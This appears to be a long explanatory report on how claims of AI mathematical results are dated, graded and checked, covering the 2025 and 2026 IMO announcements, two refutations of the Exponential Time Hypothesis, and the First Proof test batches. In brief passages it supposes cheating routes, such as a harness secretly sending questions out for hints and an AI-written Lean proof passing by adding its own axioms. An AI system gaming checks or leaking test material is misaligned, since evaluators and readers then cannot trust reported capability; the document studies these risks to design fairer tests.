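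Who can confirm a result depends on which fact needs confirming. Whoever runs the receiving mail server can confirm that the answer arrived, and anyone can compare hashes to confirm that the answer released later is the one submitted. Checking that the answer is correct usually takes an expert, or a proof-checking program and a reader who understands what the program checked. To confirm the conditions under which the AI produced the answer, someone has to watch the run, inspect complete logs or run the system themselves.

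A mathematician who reads a proof a month later can therefore confirm that it is correct, but not the other three facts. Abouzaid's confirmation that Google DeepMind's First Proof solutions had existed before the deadline covered only receipt. News reports tend to call a result "verified" in either case, so readers may assume that someone has checked all four facts.

### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

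The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. It has six problems, each worth seven points. The 2025 contest took place on Australia's Sunshine Coast. According to The Sizzle, for the first time the organisers invited AI companies to try their systems on the students' problems.

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 and 16 | Students sit the two papers, and solutions start to circulate online soon afterwards |
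| 19 | OpenAI announces a gold-medal score |
| 21 | Google DeepMind announces a gold-medal score |
| 28 | The date until which the IMO Board had asked participating companies to wait |

Neither announcement date shows that the AI's proofs came before the solutions. First Proof kept its answers sealed for eight days, but strong problem-solvers can work out Olympiad answers within hours and post them. OpenAI announced about three days after the second paper, more than enough time for a person or a search agent to collect solutions.

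OpenAI's answer to this is its account of the run. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a post in which OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the company had tested its model under the students' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet access. If so, the model could not have looked anything up, but this is the company's own description of the conditions.

#### The dispute over OpenAI's timing

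Most of the public argument was about courtesy to the students. According to aggregoctt's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, Harmonic, another AI company taking part, posted on 20 July that the IMO Board had asked it and the other participating companies to hold their results until 28 July. OpenAI had posted its result on 19 July.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the company had not been part of this arrangement. According to Brown, whom Willison quotes, OpenAI spoke to one IMO board member before posting and, at that person's request, waited until after the award ceremony. Brown says it posted at about 1 a.m. Pacific time, or 6 p.m. in eastern Australia.

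An IMO coordinator (one of the officials who mark the students' work) disagreed, telling X user Mikhail Samin that OpenAI had announced before the closing ceremony and calling its conduct "rude and inappropriate", according to ccstartup's copy of the same article (2025).

Other accounts fit Brown's version of the timing better. The blogger sragavan99 (2025), in *IMO 2025*, was disappointed with how AI companies had behaved, but placed one company's announcement within an hour after the students received their medals. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* places OpenAI's announcement between the closing ceremony and the party. The coordinator and the blogger could both be right if the ceremony continued after the medals. Either way, OpenAI waited about an hour at most.

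It is less clear whether the longer wait applied to OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the Board's original request covered "all AI labs". BestHub's *OpenAI's Controversial IMO Gold Claim Sparks Ethics Debate* reports that Joseph Myers, a long-time IMO official, discussed this with the IMO's secretary-general and said that AI developers should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. But Harmonic's post describes a request to participating companies, and OpenAI was not one of them. The Board may have meant the request for everyone while the member who spoke to Brown mentioned only the ceremony, in which case both sides' accounts would be true. A public notice with a date, an hour and the words "any developer, whether invited or not" would have prevented the confusion, though the IMO could not have forced outsiders to comply.

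The early post put the companies that had agreed to wait at a disadvantage. Google DeepMind had planned to announce on the agreed date but moved its announcement forward to 21 July. Hassabis said the company had received permission to do so. Harmonic kept to the 28th, after two larger companies had announced gold. Organisers who plan a common date should therefore decide in advance what happens if somebody breaks it. For example, they could let every participant publish 24 hours after the breach.

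#### Who graded what

OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems for 35 of 42 points. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently for the company and settled the scores by unanimous agreement, according to techandroidgu (2025). BestHub reports that none of the IMO's 91 judges evaluated OpenAI's answers. Hassabis said Google DeepMind's result was "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators and experts".

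The difference matters because 35 was the lowest score that earned a gold medal that year. A former medallist can judge whether a proof works, but a medal depends on how many points the coordinators take off for small gaps. One lost point would have turned OpenAI's gold into silver. Google DeepMind's claim to a medal-level score is therefore better supported than OpenAI's. OpenAI's five proofs may be just as correct, and OpenAI published them so that anyone could look for errors.

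Official grading did not establish the conditions of either run. Tomorrow's World Today quotes Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, as saying that graders found the AI solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". But he cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the models had used or whether people had been involved. So "certified" in Hassabis's statement applies only to the marks. Neither company had released its model, so nobody outside the companies could repeat the runs.

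Each company could easily have done better on timing by timestamping its proofs at the end of each 4.5-hour session and sending the hashes to the coordinators.

### AI entries in 2026

The 2026 Olympiad ran from 10 to 21 July in Shanghai, and students sat the papers on 15 and 16 July, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *Australia's brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). On 23 July, AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced full marks for their models. They were the first AI developers to publish scores that year.

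A week's wait counted from the end of the event would have lasted until 28 July, so by the 2025 standard these announcements came at least five days early. It is unclear whether the IMO had dropped the waiting period, shortened it or given the two companies permission to announce early.

Xiaohongshu's statement suggests that it had some arrangement with the organisers. In The Standard's version of the story, the company says that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score "under the IMO's official judging process". If coordinators marked its answers, that supports the score but does not show when they received the answers or what the model had access to. The announcement came a week after the second paper, so its date is even weaker evidence of timing than the date of OpenAI's announcement in 2025.

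The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a separate school contest, wrote this distinction into its 2026 rules for AI models. The published ranking marks the entries whose output process the jury has verified. A model that the public cannot use gets a percentile score for reference but no award. The jury may rely on information that companies disclose in confidence, and it will not release shared data without their consent (IOAI, 2026). This lets companies show the jury details they would not publish, but everyone else has to trust the jury's judgment of those details.

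### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

An open problem has no reference answers to seal and no official release. A rival can still publish first, and anyone else with the same result must then show that they did not take it from the rival. In the earlier timeline, Ta is when the rival's proof, or a usable part of it, becomes available.

This happened in October 2026 with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both found algorithms that take 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps. Since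 log log n/√log n approaches zero as n grows, this exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, so the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their results on 26 October. OpenAI was first, and Anthropic released its paper "later", Lance Fortnow wrote two days afterwards in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic says its model found the faster algorithm on 16 October, "with 14M output tokens and no human input". OpenAI's model found one on the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

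#### The evidence for 16 October

Anthropic's claimed discovery date rests on its own statement. The preprint server Hexagon received Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) at 05:12:41 UTC on 27 October (10:12 p.m. on the 26th in California). An outside platform recorded that time, but it is more than ten days after the claimed discovery and also after OpenAI's announcement. Fortnow's post of 28 October links to a specific version of the paper on GitHub, and the web address includes the identifier that Git computed from the contents. That identifier would expose a later change to the text, but it doesn't help establish an earlier date.

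The paper's contents don't settle the matter either. If OpenAI released its proof at the very start of 26 October, California time, Anthropic had about 22 hours before the paper reached Hexagon. Nobody could write, typeset and formalise a result like this by hand in that time, but a company with many AI agents might. At 100 tokens a second, a single model would need about 39 hours to write 14 million tokens, and ten working in parallel would need less than four. Agents that had read a finished proof would probably need far fewer tokens than the original search used.

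The two papers state the same running time, which could be a sign of copying or could equally mean that the same natural idea leads to the same bound. Similar results from different teams are becoming less surprising. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that in July 2026 an MIT doctoral student and two University of California cryptographers separately used the same OpenAI model on one cryptography problem and produced two proofs.

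Both companies formalised their proofs in Lean, but OpenAI's Lean proof covers only the slightly slower time 2^O(n (log log n)²/√log n), while Anthropic's covers the main theorem of its paper. Anthropic therefore cannot have obtained its Lean proof simply by rewording OpenAI's, and making the stronger version within a day would have been a substantial piece of work. It seems more likely that Anthropic had the result beforehand, and nothing suggests otherwise. But this argument supports only a date before 26 October, not the 16th specifically.

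OpenAI's date is potentially better supported, because people outside the company knew about the result before its release. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside examination, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. In their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, the reviewers wrote that OpenAI had told them of a claimed refutation and planned to release the documents. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo said the first version OpenAI sent them was completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before publication. Novaknown adds that the rewriting took ten days. OpenAI's manuscript is dated 25 October, so the rewriting must have begun around the 15th or 16th, which roughly matches the company's account. The reviewers could settle the matter by publishing the date and hash of the first file they received.

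The same outside contact also made a leak possible. The three reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreement, so they were free to talk. Just hearing that ETH was false would have helped a rival, who could then stop trying to prove it and assign every agent to finding a faster algorithm. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic heard such news. But to show independence from OpenAI's result, Anthropic would need evidence dated before the first outsider learned of that result, and a proof dated 25 October might not be early enough.

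#### What would have been enough

A hash of the algorithm and its proof, timestamped on 16 October, would have settled whether Anthropic had them by then. With a ten-day lead, even the least precise methods would have worked, including a Bitcoin timestamp, which is reliable to within a day, and a newspaper notice. Anthropic could have kept the timestamp private until the 26th and so revealed nothing to OpenAI.

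The file would have needed to contain the actual argument, since a note saying only "ETH is false" could have been a guess. Anthropic says its model found the core algorithm on the 16th, so the earliest file might have been rough and incomplete. That would have been fine if the company had timestamped the later drafts and the Lean files separately and published them all. Readers could then have seen which parts of the proof existed on which day.

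An outside reader could have provided the same evidence, but the three best-known candidates were already reviewing OpenAI's proof. Sending them Anthropic's proof too would have given them early access to both companies' work. Anthropic could instead have sent an encrypted copy to a university library or a law firm and released the key on the 26th.

No timestamp could have supported the claim of "no human input". To support that claim, Anthropic would need to let someone inspect the complete log of the run, including the instructions the model received and every page or file it opened. The log would also be the best evidence that the model had no access to OpenAI's work. Anthropic could timestamp it along with the proof.

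#### Who has confirmed the mathematics

The evidence that the proofs are correct is much stronger than the evidence for their dates. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, whoever wrote it. People still need to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file means what the paper claims, because comparing hashes can only show whether two files are identical.

An outside researcher, Szeider, did this work for OpenAI's proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider declines to judge the proof itself but finds that the Lean file correctly states the intended result, with a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also calculates that the algorithm behind the paper's main bound is an ordinary exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it offers no speedup in practice. According to Anthropic's own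 paper, AI models compared the Lean version of its proof with the printed one. Novaknown reports that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers.

Both companies' Lean proofs measured running time on a theoretical machine, while the papers stated it for an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, another outsider, pointed out this gap on the day of the announcements, and on 6 November he reported checks that connected the two for both proofs. He disclosed that Claude agents wrote the connection. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs by 28 October, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later. New proofs are especially good evidence that ETH is false, because they need not repeat an error in the original.

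None of this work shows what either company had on 16 October. The three reviewers wrote that their involvement "should not be taken as certification of the claim". They plan an online meeting before the end of 2026, and there may be a conference in 2027, but even full agreement on the proof at those meetings would not establish Anthropic's date.

### Choosing a confirmer

The reliability of a confirmation depends on the confirmer's independence, access and competence. The people who have confirmed these results had different strengths among these three.

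| Confirmer | Independence | Access | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO coordinators, for Google DeepMind | Not employed by the company, but they had invited it | The written solutions | Very high, since they mark the contest |
| Former medallists, for OpenAI | Chosen by the company | The written solutions | High for the proofs, lower for official marks |
| Williams, Impagliazzo and Paturi, for OpenAI | Recruited at the company's request, but unpaid and free to speak | An early version of the proof | Very high |
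| Other copies of Claude, for Anthropic | None | The paper and the Lean files | High, but with the same weaknesses as the system that wrote the proof |
| Szeider, for OpenAI's Lean file | Not recruited by the company | Public files | High |

Having several confirmers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three graders has a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw. If they work independently, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they share a blind spot, the chance that all three miss it could be close to 20%, and their unanimous verdict would be little more reliable than a single grader's. Graders who trained together may share blind spots, and copies of a single model are more likely to. Lean avoids this problem for the steps of a proof because a separate program checks them, but readers still have to check that the formal theorem matches the printed one.

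Access is often the weakest of the three. Impagliazzo and Paturi probably know more about ETH than anyone else, but expertise does not help them tell whether a model received a hint. A junior technician who watched the whole run would be a better witness to that.

Money can compromise a confirmer's independence, for instance when a company pays the organisers who assess it, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. How much this matters depends on what they confirm. If a funded organiser calls a published proof correct, any expert can read the proof and object. If the organiser confirms when a file arrived, an outside timestamp can show whether that is plausible. But if the organiser reports that nobody helped the model, and only the organiser and the company have seen the logs, outsiders cannot check. Funded organisers should publish the amount and terms of the funding before the test, and have someone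 the company does not pay confirm the run conditions. Their contract should also let them publish a bad result without the company's approval, so that the company cannot restrict them to reporting successes.

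## Human help, selection and unreported attempts

An output with an accurate timestamp can still mislead readers about the AI that produced it. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states the general claim that some AI tools will do some mathematical research tasks at some expense, with some human supervision and some rate of success. It leaves these details open, and a date doesn't supply them. A reader who knows only that a correct proof existed on 13 February can't tell whether the system wrote it alone on the first try or on the thirtieth with a mathematician guiding it.

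### Human help in OpenAI's attempts

The First Proof organisers wanted to know what AI can do "without an expert in the loop", as Abouzaid and colleagues put it. Their website's standard for an autonomous answer, quoted by Feng and colleagues, was that the AI should not rely on people for mathematical ideas or for help to "isolate the core of the problem".

OpenAI said its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful earlier. They also asked it for clarifications after expert comments, picked the best of a few attempts, and arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. Because the model was still in training, different attempts could come from different versions of it. OpenAI called the work a "fast sprint" and said the process was less clean than it would like in a "properly controlled evaluation".

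Suggesting a strategy can be substantial help even if the model thought of it first. If the model has sketched eight approaches and only one can work, someone who points to that one rules out seven dead ends. Recognising a promising approach is a large part of research, and doing it for the model comes close to isolating the core of the problem.

A request for clarification is harder to classify. Feng and colleagues thought that a proof might still count as autonomous after such a request if the full transcript is public and observers agree that the person added no mathematics. But they noted that only an expert knows which step to ask about. In their own solution to problem 8, for example, one expert called the step that extends local smoothings of a surface along its edges the "shakiest part". A request for more detail there would have contained no mathematics, but it would have shown the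 agent where its proof was weakest. The team never asked, and two of the seven experts judged the proof incomplete. OpenAI did make such requests, but does not say for which problems.

People set up the exchanges with ChatGPT, but the exchanges themselves were not human input. Because of them, some of the proofs are the work of two AI systems and are weaker evidence of what the new model could do alone.

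Other participants also found that they had to keep prompting. Armstrong and colleagues mostly used two kinds of message, one asking the model to brainstorm further and the other telling it to audit its proof ruthlessly. Neither contains any mathematics. A simple program could send the audit request after every draft, but somebody had to notice when the model was stuck to send the brainstorming request.

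Michael Harris, introducing Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* as a guest post on his blog, wrote that OpenAI's human input was "strictly against the rules". That is a fair reading of the website, although the organisers later said they had enforced no rules, and OpenAI itself disclosed the help. The five solutions OpenAI still stands by are best treated as evidence of what its model could do in a week with help from expert staff.

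Nobody outside an AI company can tell how much its staff contributed to a solution. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that Google and OpenAI together solved eight problems at least partially, while the public efforts managed three. He lists undisclosed human input, better unreleased models and better software for coordinating them as possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI has since developed a prompting technique that it says would give similar results without human intervention, but The Stack reports that the company had tested it on only one of the proofs.

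### Choosing between Aletheia's two agents

Google DeepMind's team kept people out of the writing. It pasted the questions into Aletheia unchanged, then used one fixed prompt to have Gemini 3 Deep Think check and typeset each proof. In this step, Gemini also rewrote Aletheia A's proofs of problems 5 and 7. Experts then judged the results, and nobody replied to the agents, even to ask about a point the experts did not understand.

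The team did choose between the two agents, however, naming a preferred solution for each of the six problems with an answer. It admits that it used its own expertise to do so. In its reading, the rules did not forbid this, because they restricted what people could contribute to a proof, and choosing between two finished proofs changes neither. But the team also wrote that selection offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with the AI's ability. If a system writes one sound proof and one faulty proof and can't distinguish them, the person who picks the sound one does part of the work.

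According to the team's final verdicts, Aletheia A solved four problems (2, 5, 9 and 10) and Aletheia B solved five (2, 7, 8, 9 and 10), counting the disputed problem 8. Taking the better answer each time gives the published total of six. Both agents were right on three problems and only one was right on the other three, so choosing by coin toss would have given 4.5 on average, 1.5 fewer than always choosing the better answer.

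Expert judgment probably accounted for less than that. On problem 5, the team had read only Aletheia A's answer before the deadline, so it had no real choice to make. Expert judgment could therefore have affected the selection only on problems 7 and 8.

The e-mail to the organisers already named a first choice for each problem, so the team could not have used the official proofs to make these choices. This matters most for problem 7. Aletheia A's attempt assumes that a certain count, the Euler characteristic, doubles when a space is replaced by a two-fold cover, which can fail for infinite spaces. The organisers' comments, published with the solutions, describe this mistake, so anyone choosing after the release could have discarded the attempt in minutes.

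The flaw is hard to find without the comments. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a test of a checking agent on both proofs of problem 7. The study found that GPT-5.4 had difficulty refuting the error precisely and that an unguided agent could easily drift into side issues. The researchers therefore helped the checker before the test by cutting Aletheia A's attempt down to the first of its two arguments and adding a missing assumption.

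A system can also choose among its own drafts, a strategy known as best-of-n. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares this to several students working separately and then submitting only their best solution. This makes it unfair to compare the system's result with a single student's, but the system does make the choice itself. Later users therefore get this ability, but not the help of Google DeepMind's experts.

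Problems 2 and 9 had three attempts each, despite the label "best of two". The team had also started a third version of Aletheia, which used more computing power on each answer, and stopped it to save money soon after it had produced solutions to those two problems. To keep to two attempts per problem, the team then held Aletheia B back from them until the last evening and did not read its answers. All three attempts at each problem turned out to be correct, so the score would be the same with only two.

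### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

In the earlier example, 20 hashed drafts, each with a 10% chance of being correct, had an 88% chance of including at least one correct one. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A reader who hears of one success usually wants to know how good the system is. The table compares a weak system that succeeds in 10% of attempts with a strong one that succeeds in 50%. The last column shows how many times more likely the strong system is to have at least one success to report.

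| Attempts | Weak system succeeds at least once | Strong system succeeds at least once | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 19% | 75% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 41% | 97% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65% | 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 88% | Almost 100% | 1.1 |

A success in a single announced attempt is good evidence that the system is strong, but at least one success in 20 attempts is almost no evidence, because the weak system would probably have managed that too. Readers can't tell which row applies unless the developer gives the number of attempts, and OpenAI's "a few" could mean three or five.

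Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If a system always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine, its average is also 10%, but 20 attempts at each problem solve no more than one attempt does. The 88% is therefore the most that repetition could give a system with that average. Aletheia's results show a mild version of this overlap. Two agents solved four and five problems out of ten. If their successes were independent, they would together solve seven on average, but they solved six.

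Repeated attempts can also make a model appear to improve. In James R. Lee's account of OpenAI's week, the model solved more problems as its training continued. Suppose a model never improves and makes one attempt a day at each of ten problems, with a 10% chance of success each time. On average, it will have solved one problem after the first day and about five after a week. OpenAI's model may well have improved, since the company was training it to be more rigorous. But without knowing the number of attempts per day, outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from improvement and how much from repeated attempts.

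The same calculation applies to 20 teams that make one attempt each. On average two of them succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 88%. If only successful teams announce their results, the public hears, accurately, about a system that solved the problem on its first try. All 20 teams may have behaved honestly, and even a complete transcript from a successful team would not include the other teams' attempts. A team can correct for its own repeated attempts by publishing them all, but correcting for the silent teams requires knowing about every entry.

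Little is publicly known about many of the attempts on First Proof. Howlett quotes Daniel Litt's estimate that the models solved about eight problems between them and also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The eight are the combined total for OpenAI and Aletheia, neither of which solved more than six. Feng and colleagues write that their study is "not representative of Google's collective efforts" on the test, so other groups at the company evidently tried the problems too. The paper describes only one of these other efforts, in which two people got a correct solution to problem 10 from the public Gemini 3 Deep Think model by sampling its outputs and combining the best parts.

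Private submissions and unrevealed hashes make these problems worse because they let a developer choose a draft, or stay silent, after seeing the reference answer. The timestamp is meant to protect readers, but here it makes the late choice look legitimate. If a team had to post one of its 20 drafts publicly before the deadline and could not tell which was right, its chance of success would be 10%, instead of the 88% it has when it can choose after seeing the answer.

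### Transcripts, logs and commitments

The most direct evidence of autonomy is a transcript of everything people typed and the system produced. For the smaller community round in the summer of 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues asked participants for a transcript that fully specified the human involvement and a record of tokens or cost. They said they would not formally verify autonomy or correctness.

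Such a transcript may not exist for OpenAI's attempts in February. The Stack reports that the researchers did not keep clear records. The simulated prompts in the company's later appendix illustrate the kind of help the model received, but they can't show how often it received that help or on which problems.

Google DeepMind published its raw prompts and outputs with a human-AI interaction card, a short chart of who contributed what and in which order. The card shows two human inputs, the question and the checking prompt, each followed by a model's response. It omits the choice between the agents and the abandoned third version, both of which the paper describes elsewhere. A better card would include these, along with the number of runs and who selected the final answer.

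Token logs help expose missing drafts, though they don't record work a mathematician does on paper. If the logs show 50 million tokens and the published transcripts account for only five million, the developer should explain the difference. For First Proof's second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues required every system to log its input, output and reasoning tokens (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). Feng and colleagues give Aletheia's computing cost only as a multiple of the cost for an earlier problem, so outsiders can't compare it with a bill.

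Developers can also fix the conditions before they start. They would put the following into a file, publish its hash before the first run, and release the file with the results:

- the exact prompts, including any standard follow-up messages
- the model version, the settings and the code that runs the system
- the number of runs per problem, and what counts as a run
- the rule for choosing the final answer, and who applies it

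The commitment stops a developer from later replacing a prompt full of hints with one without hints, or from calling the best of 20 runs the best of two. It needs to define a run carefully, because one run of Aletheia includes many exchanges between a part that writes proofs and a part that checks them, and on problem 7 the cost was about ten times higher than the team had seen before. The commitment also has to cover the whole company, since a team can keep its promise of two runs while colleagues on other teams make 50.

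#### Who can check a transcript

A commitment does not show that the stated prompts led to the published output, and a developer can edit or shorten a transcript before releasing it. Outsiders can look for gaps in the timestamps and check that the token counts add up, but a careful forgery would pass both tests.

As with shared chatbot links, an outside record exists only if the participant uses another company's model without zero data retention. A developer that runs an unreleased model on its own computers would have to give an auditor access to the logs during the work, because an auditor who arrives afterwards sees only what the developer kept.

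Anyone with access to the same model can also run the committed prompts again. The output will differ each time, so this tests the model's success rate. A system that solves a problem 30% of the time would fail 20 times in a row in fewer than one case in a thousand. At a 10% success rate, this would happen 12% of the time, so 20 failures would not show that somebody had helped with the original run. OpenAI's model was also changing, so a rerun needs the version from the day of the original run. The company could have saved each version and published a hash of its weights, the numbers that define the model.

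Credit may be unclear even when the records are honest and complete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks whether people or AI systems have solved certain open problems, credits AI only if the core ideas came unambiguously from it, and relies heavily on what the authors report. In August 2026 it credited humans with solving the inverse Galois problem for the group M₂₃, a problem in algebra. One of the authors had said that it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. In Scientific American, Lauren Williams raised the same difficulty about First Proof, asking how anyone could judge the human and AI shares of the work once people were involved. She and her colleagues ran the AI systems themselves for First Proof's second batch, and they rate the systems' autonomy in that batch as "near-guaranteed".

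### Corrections after the release

OpenAI withdrew its claim about problem 2 within a week of posting its attempts. Mathematicians had pointed to possible gaps in at least one of its six favoured solutions by the time Scientific American reported on the release.

The problem asks whether a single function W can make a certain integral finite and non-zero for every member of a family, using a second function that may differ for each member. Paul Nelson, who contributed the problem, described in the official comments how models had failed in the organisers' trials. Some attempts used a different W for each member, which makes the problem much easier. The best attempt found a suitable W but relied on a second function with properties that no such function has. OpenAI cites these comments among its reasons for withdrawing the claim, but does not say what was wrong with its own proof.

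This was a grading error. It lowers OpenAI's count from six to five but doesn't change when the company produced the proof. If OpenAI repaired the proof now, the new version might be correct, but it would date from after the release and could draw on Nelson's comments, so the count should stay at five however small the repair.

Experts sometimes disagree about grades because they interpret the grading standard differently. Feng and colleagues counted a proof as correct if a journal could publish it after minor revisions. On problem 8, they found that the experts largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about which revisions count as minor.

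Formal proofs can prevent many grading errors, but the formal theorem may not match the printed one. Shortly before the First Proof release, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that an AI-written proof in Lean can also be worthless if it adds its own axioms.

Correcting the mistaken verdict on Aletheia A's solution to problem 10 settled its grading, but the correction cannot establish an earlier date for the solution if the file was missing from the e-mail. Experts now consider this solution better than Aletheia B's. The team still presents B's as its answer because it had named B's as its first choice before the release.

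## Designs that need no proof of timing

The entrants in First Proof's first round needed timestamps, receipts and transcripts because they worked unobserved while the answers already existed. An organiser can avoid the need for such evidence by running the systems before publishing anything. Freezing the system, or its prediction, before the answer exists also works, because there is then nothing to copy.

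### First Proof's second batch

For their second batch, the First Proof organisers ran every system themselves. They set up a non-profit foundation and followed this schedule:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| March to May | Mathematicians submit solved, unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages |
| 23 to 30 April | The contributors try the problems on public models |
| 28 May to 1 June | The organisers run four AI systems on the ten chosen problems |
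| 4 to 8 June | Referees grade the solutions, and the editors settle the verdicts |
| 10 June | The organisers publish the problems, both sets of solutions, the referees' reports, the code and the logs |

Abouzaid and colleagues accepted only systems built on models that the public could use by 28 May. An entry could be a single model with a fixed prompt, or a harness, which is code that calls one or more models many times and has them check each other's work. Each entry had to take all ten problems as input, finish within 24 hours without further interaction, and log every token. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three academic teams entered harnesses: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, one from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Momus from Princeton.

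For each system, the organisers started a fresh virtual machine in their own Amazon cloud account and copied in the code and the problems. When the run ended, they collected the outputs and logs and deleted the machine. Renting the machines cost less than $35 in total.

The questions stayed private until 10 June, so Ts came before both Tq and Tr. Entrants who haven't seen a question can't type a hint or pick the best of 20 drafts. Outsiders still have to trust the organisers' dates, but the entrants, who would gain most from a false date, have no part in setting them.

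Running the systems does not remove the need to audit older literature for earlier versions of a solution, which is as necessary here as in an open contest. On problem 1, from computability theory, all three referees of the UCLA solution objected that it did not cite similar published arguments, including one in a paper by Turetsky. One referee of the problem thought an expert who knew this work well could solve it in a few hours.

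The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and 30 referees met at Harvard to grade the solutions. Each solution had two or three referees. There were 39 solutions, because a technical fault left ProofCouncil without one for problem 6. A solution passed if the editors rated it "essentially flawless" or in need of minor revisions. To separate minor from major revisions, referees asked themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without checking the fix themselves.

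Expert referees judged every answer, and at least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. Two more problems received a solution that needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on problem 4, in metric geometry. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the seven is a combined total, not the score of any one system. ProofCouncil had the best score, which Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives as six. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives it as six or seven, because some answers fell on the border between minor and major revisions.

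### What the second batch gave up

The rule about public models excluded some of the strongest systems. Castelvecchi names Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers turned down offers to test internal models. Lauren Williams told him that a public service for mathematicians has to test models they can use. The mathematician Kevin Barreto told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see the companies' internal models tested, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is". Both aims are reasonable, but the June results covered only models available to mathematicians that month, not the companies' internal ones.

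The virtual machines also had an open outbound connection, because the code had to call the companies' models and fetch some papers. A dishonest entrant could have hidden an instruction in the harness to send the questions to a colleague and wait for a hint. The organisers published the code and logs, so such a trick would probably have been discovered. They could have made cheating harder still by allowing connections only to a short list of addresses.

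Entrants supplied their own keys for any model services their systems needed. The owner of an account can often see what is sent through it, so an entrant might have been able to read the questions during the run. Organisers can prevent this by opening the accounts themselves and billing the entrants.

Every question also went to a model vendor's servers, and a vendor could in theory recognise the test and pass the questions to a better model or a team of mathematicians. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took 5.8 hours for the nine problems with a recorded time, an average of about 39 minutes each. Experts could hardly have written research proofs that quickly, though an unreleased model could have. There is no sign that OpenAI did this. Because the model was public, anyone could run the same prompt and check whether the results were suspiciously worse than those reported.

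Protecting the questions before the test also limited which models the organisers could use to screen out easy problems. They left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the strongest model in the actual test, out of the pre-tests because it was not available in April under zero data retention, a vendor's commitment to keep no copy. The models they did use had 30 minutes per query and solved none of the ten problems.

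The mathematician Anna Gilbert, who took part in the pre-tests, writes in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the zero-retention versions invented references and did not search the web. Another drawback is therefore that they are poor tools for finding earlier versions of an answer. Some participants had the impression that the models' proofs were more often correct without web access.

Problems can also become too easy between selection and testing. The models struggled with one step of Gilbert's own problem, which combined probability and graph theory. But over the following weeks OpenAI announced so many results in combinatorics that this step no longer seemed hard enough. The problem went into the public set for the community round instead.

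#### Who paid

The four runs cost about $9,100 in model use: $4,799 for the UCLA harness, $3,186 for ProofCouncil, about $1,014 for Momus and $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil's total included $951 for problem 4, which it did not solve. The foundation spent more on the referees, each of whom received some research funding.

The foundation asked for donations from the companies whose systems it was considering. OpenAI and Anthropic gave money without conditions, and OpenAI was also an entrant. The money paid for creating problems and assessing solutions, and the editors and directors received none of it. Contributors had to promise not to work for AI companies from March to September.

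These rules limit the conflict of interest but don't remove it. The referees didn't know which system they were grading, but the editors, who decided the final verdicts, did. Publishing each referee's report next to the verdict makes favouritism easier to spot, and the foundation promises to publish full accounts of its expenses.

### The third batch

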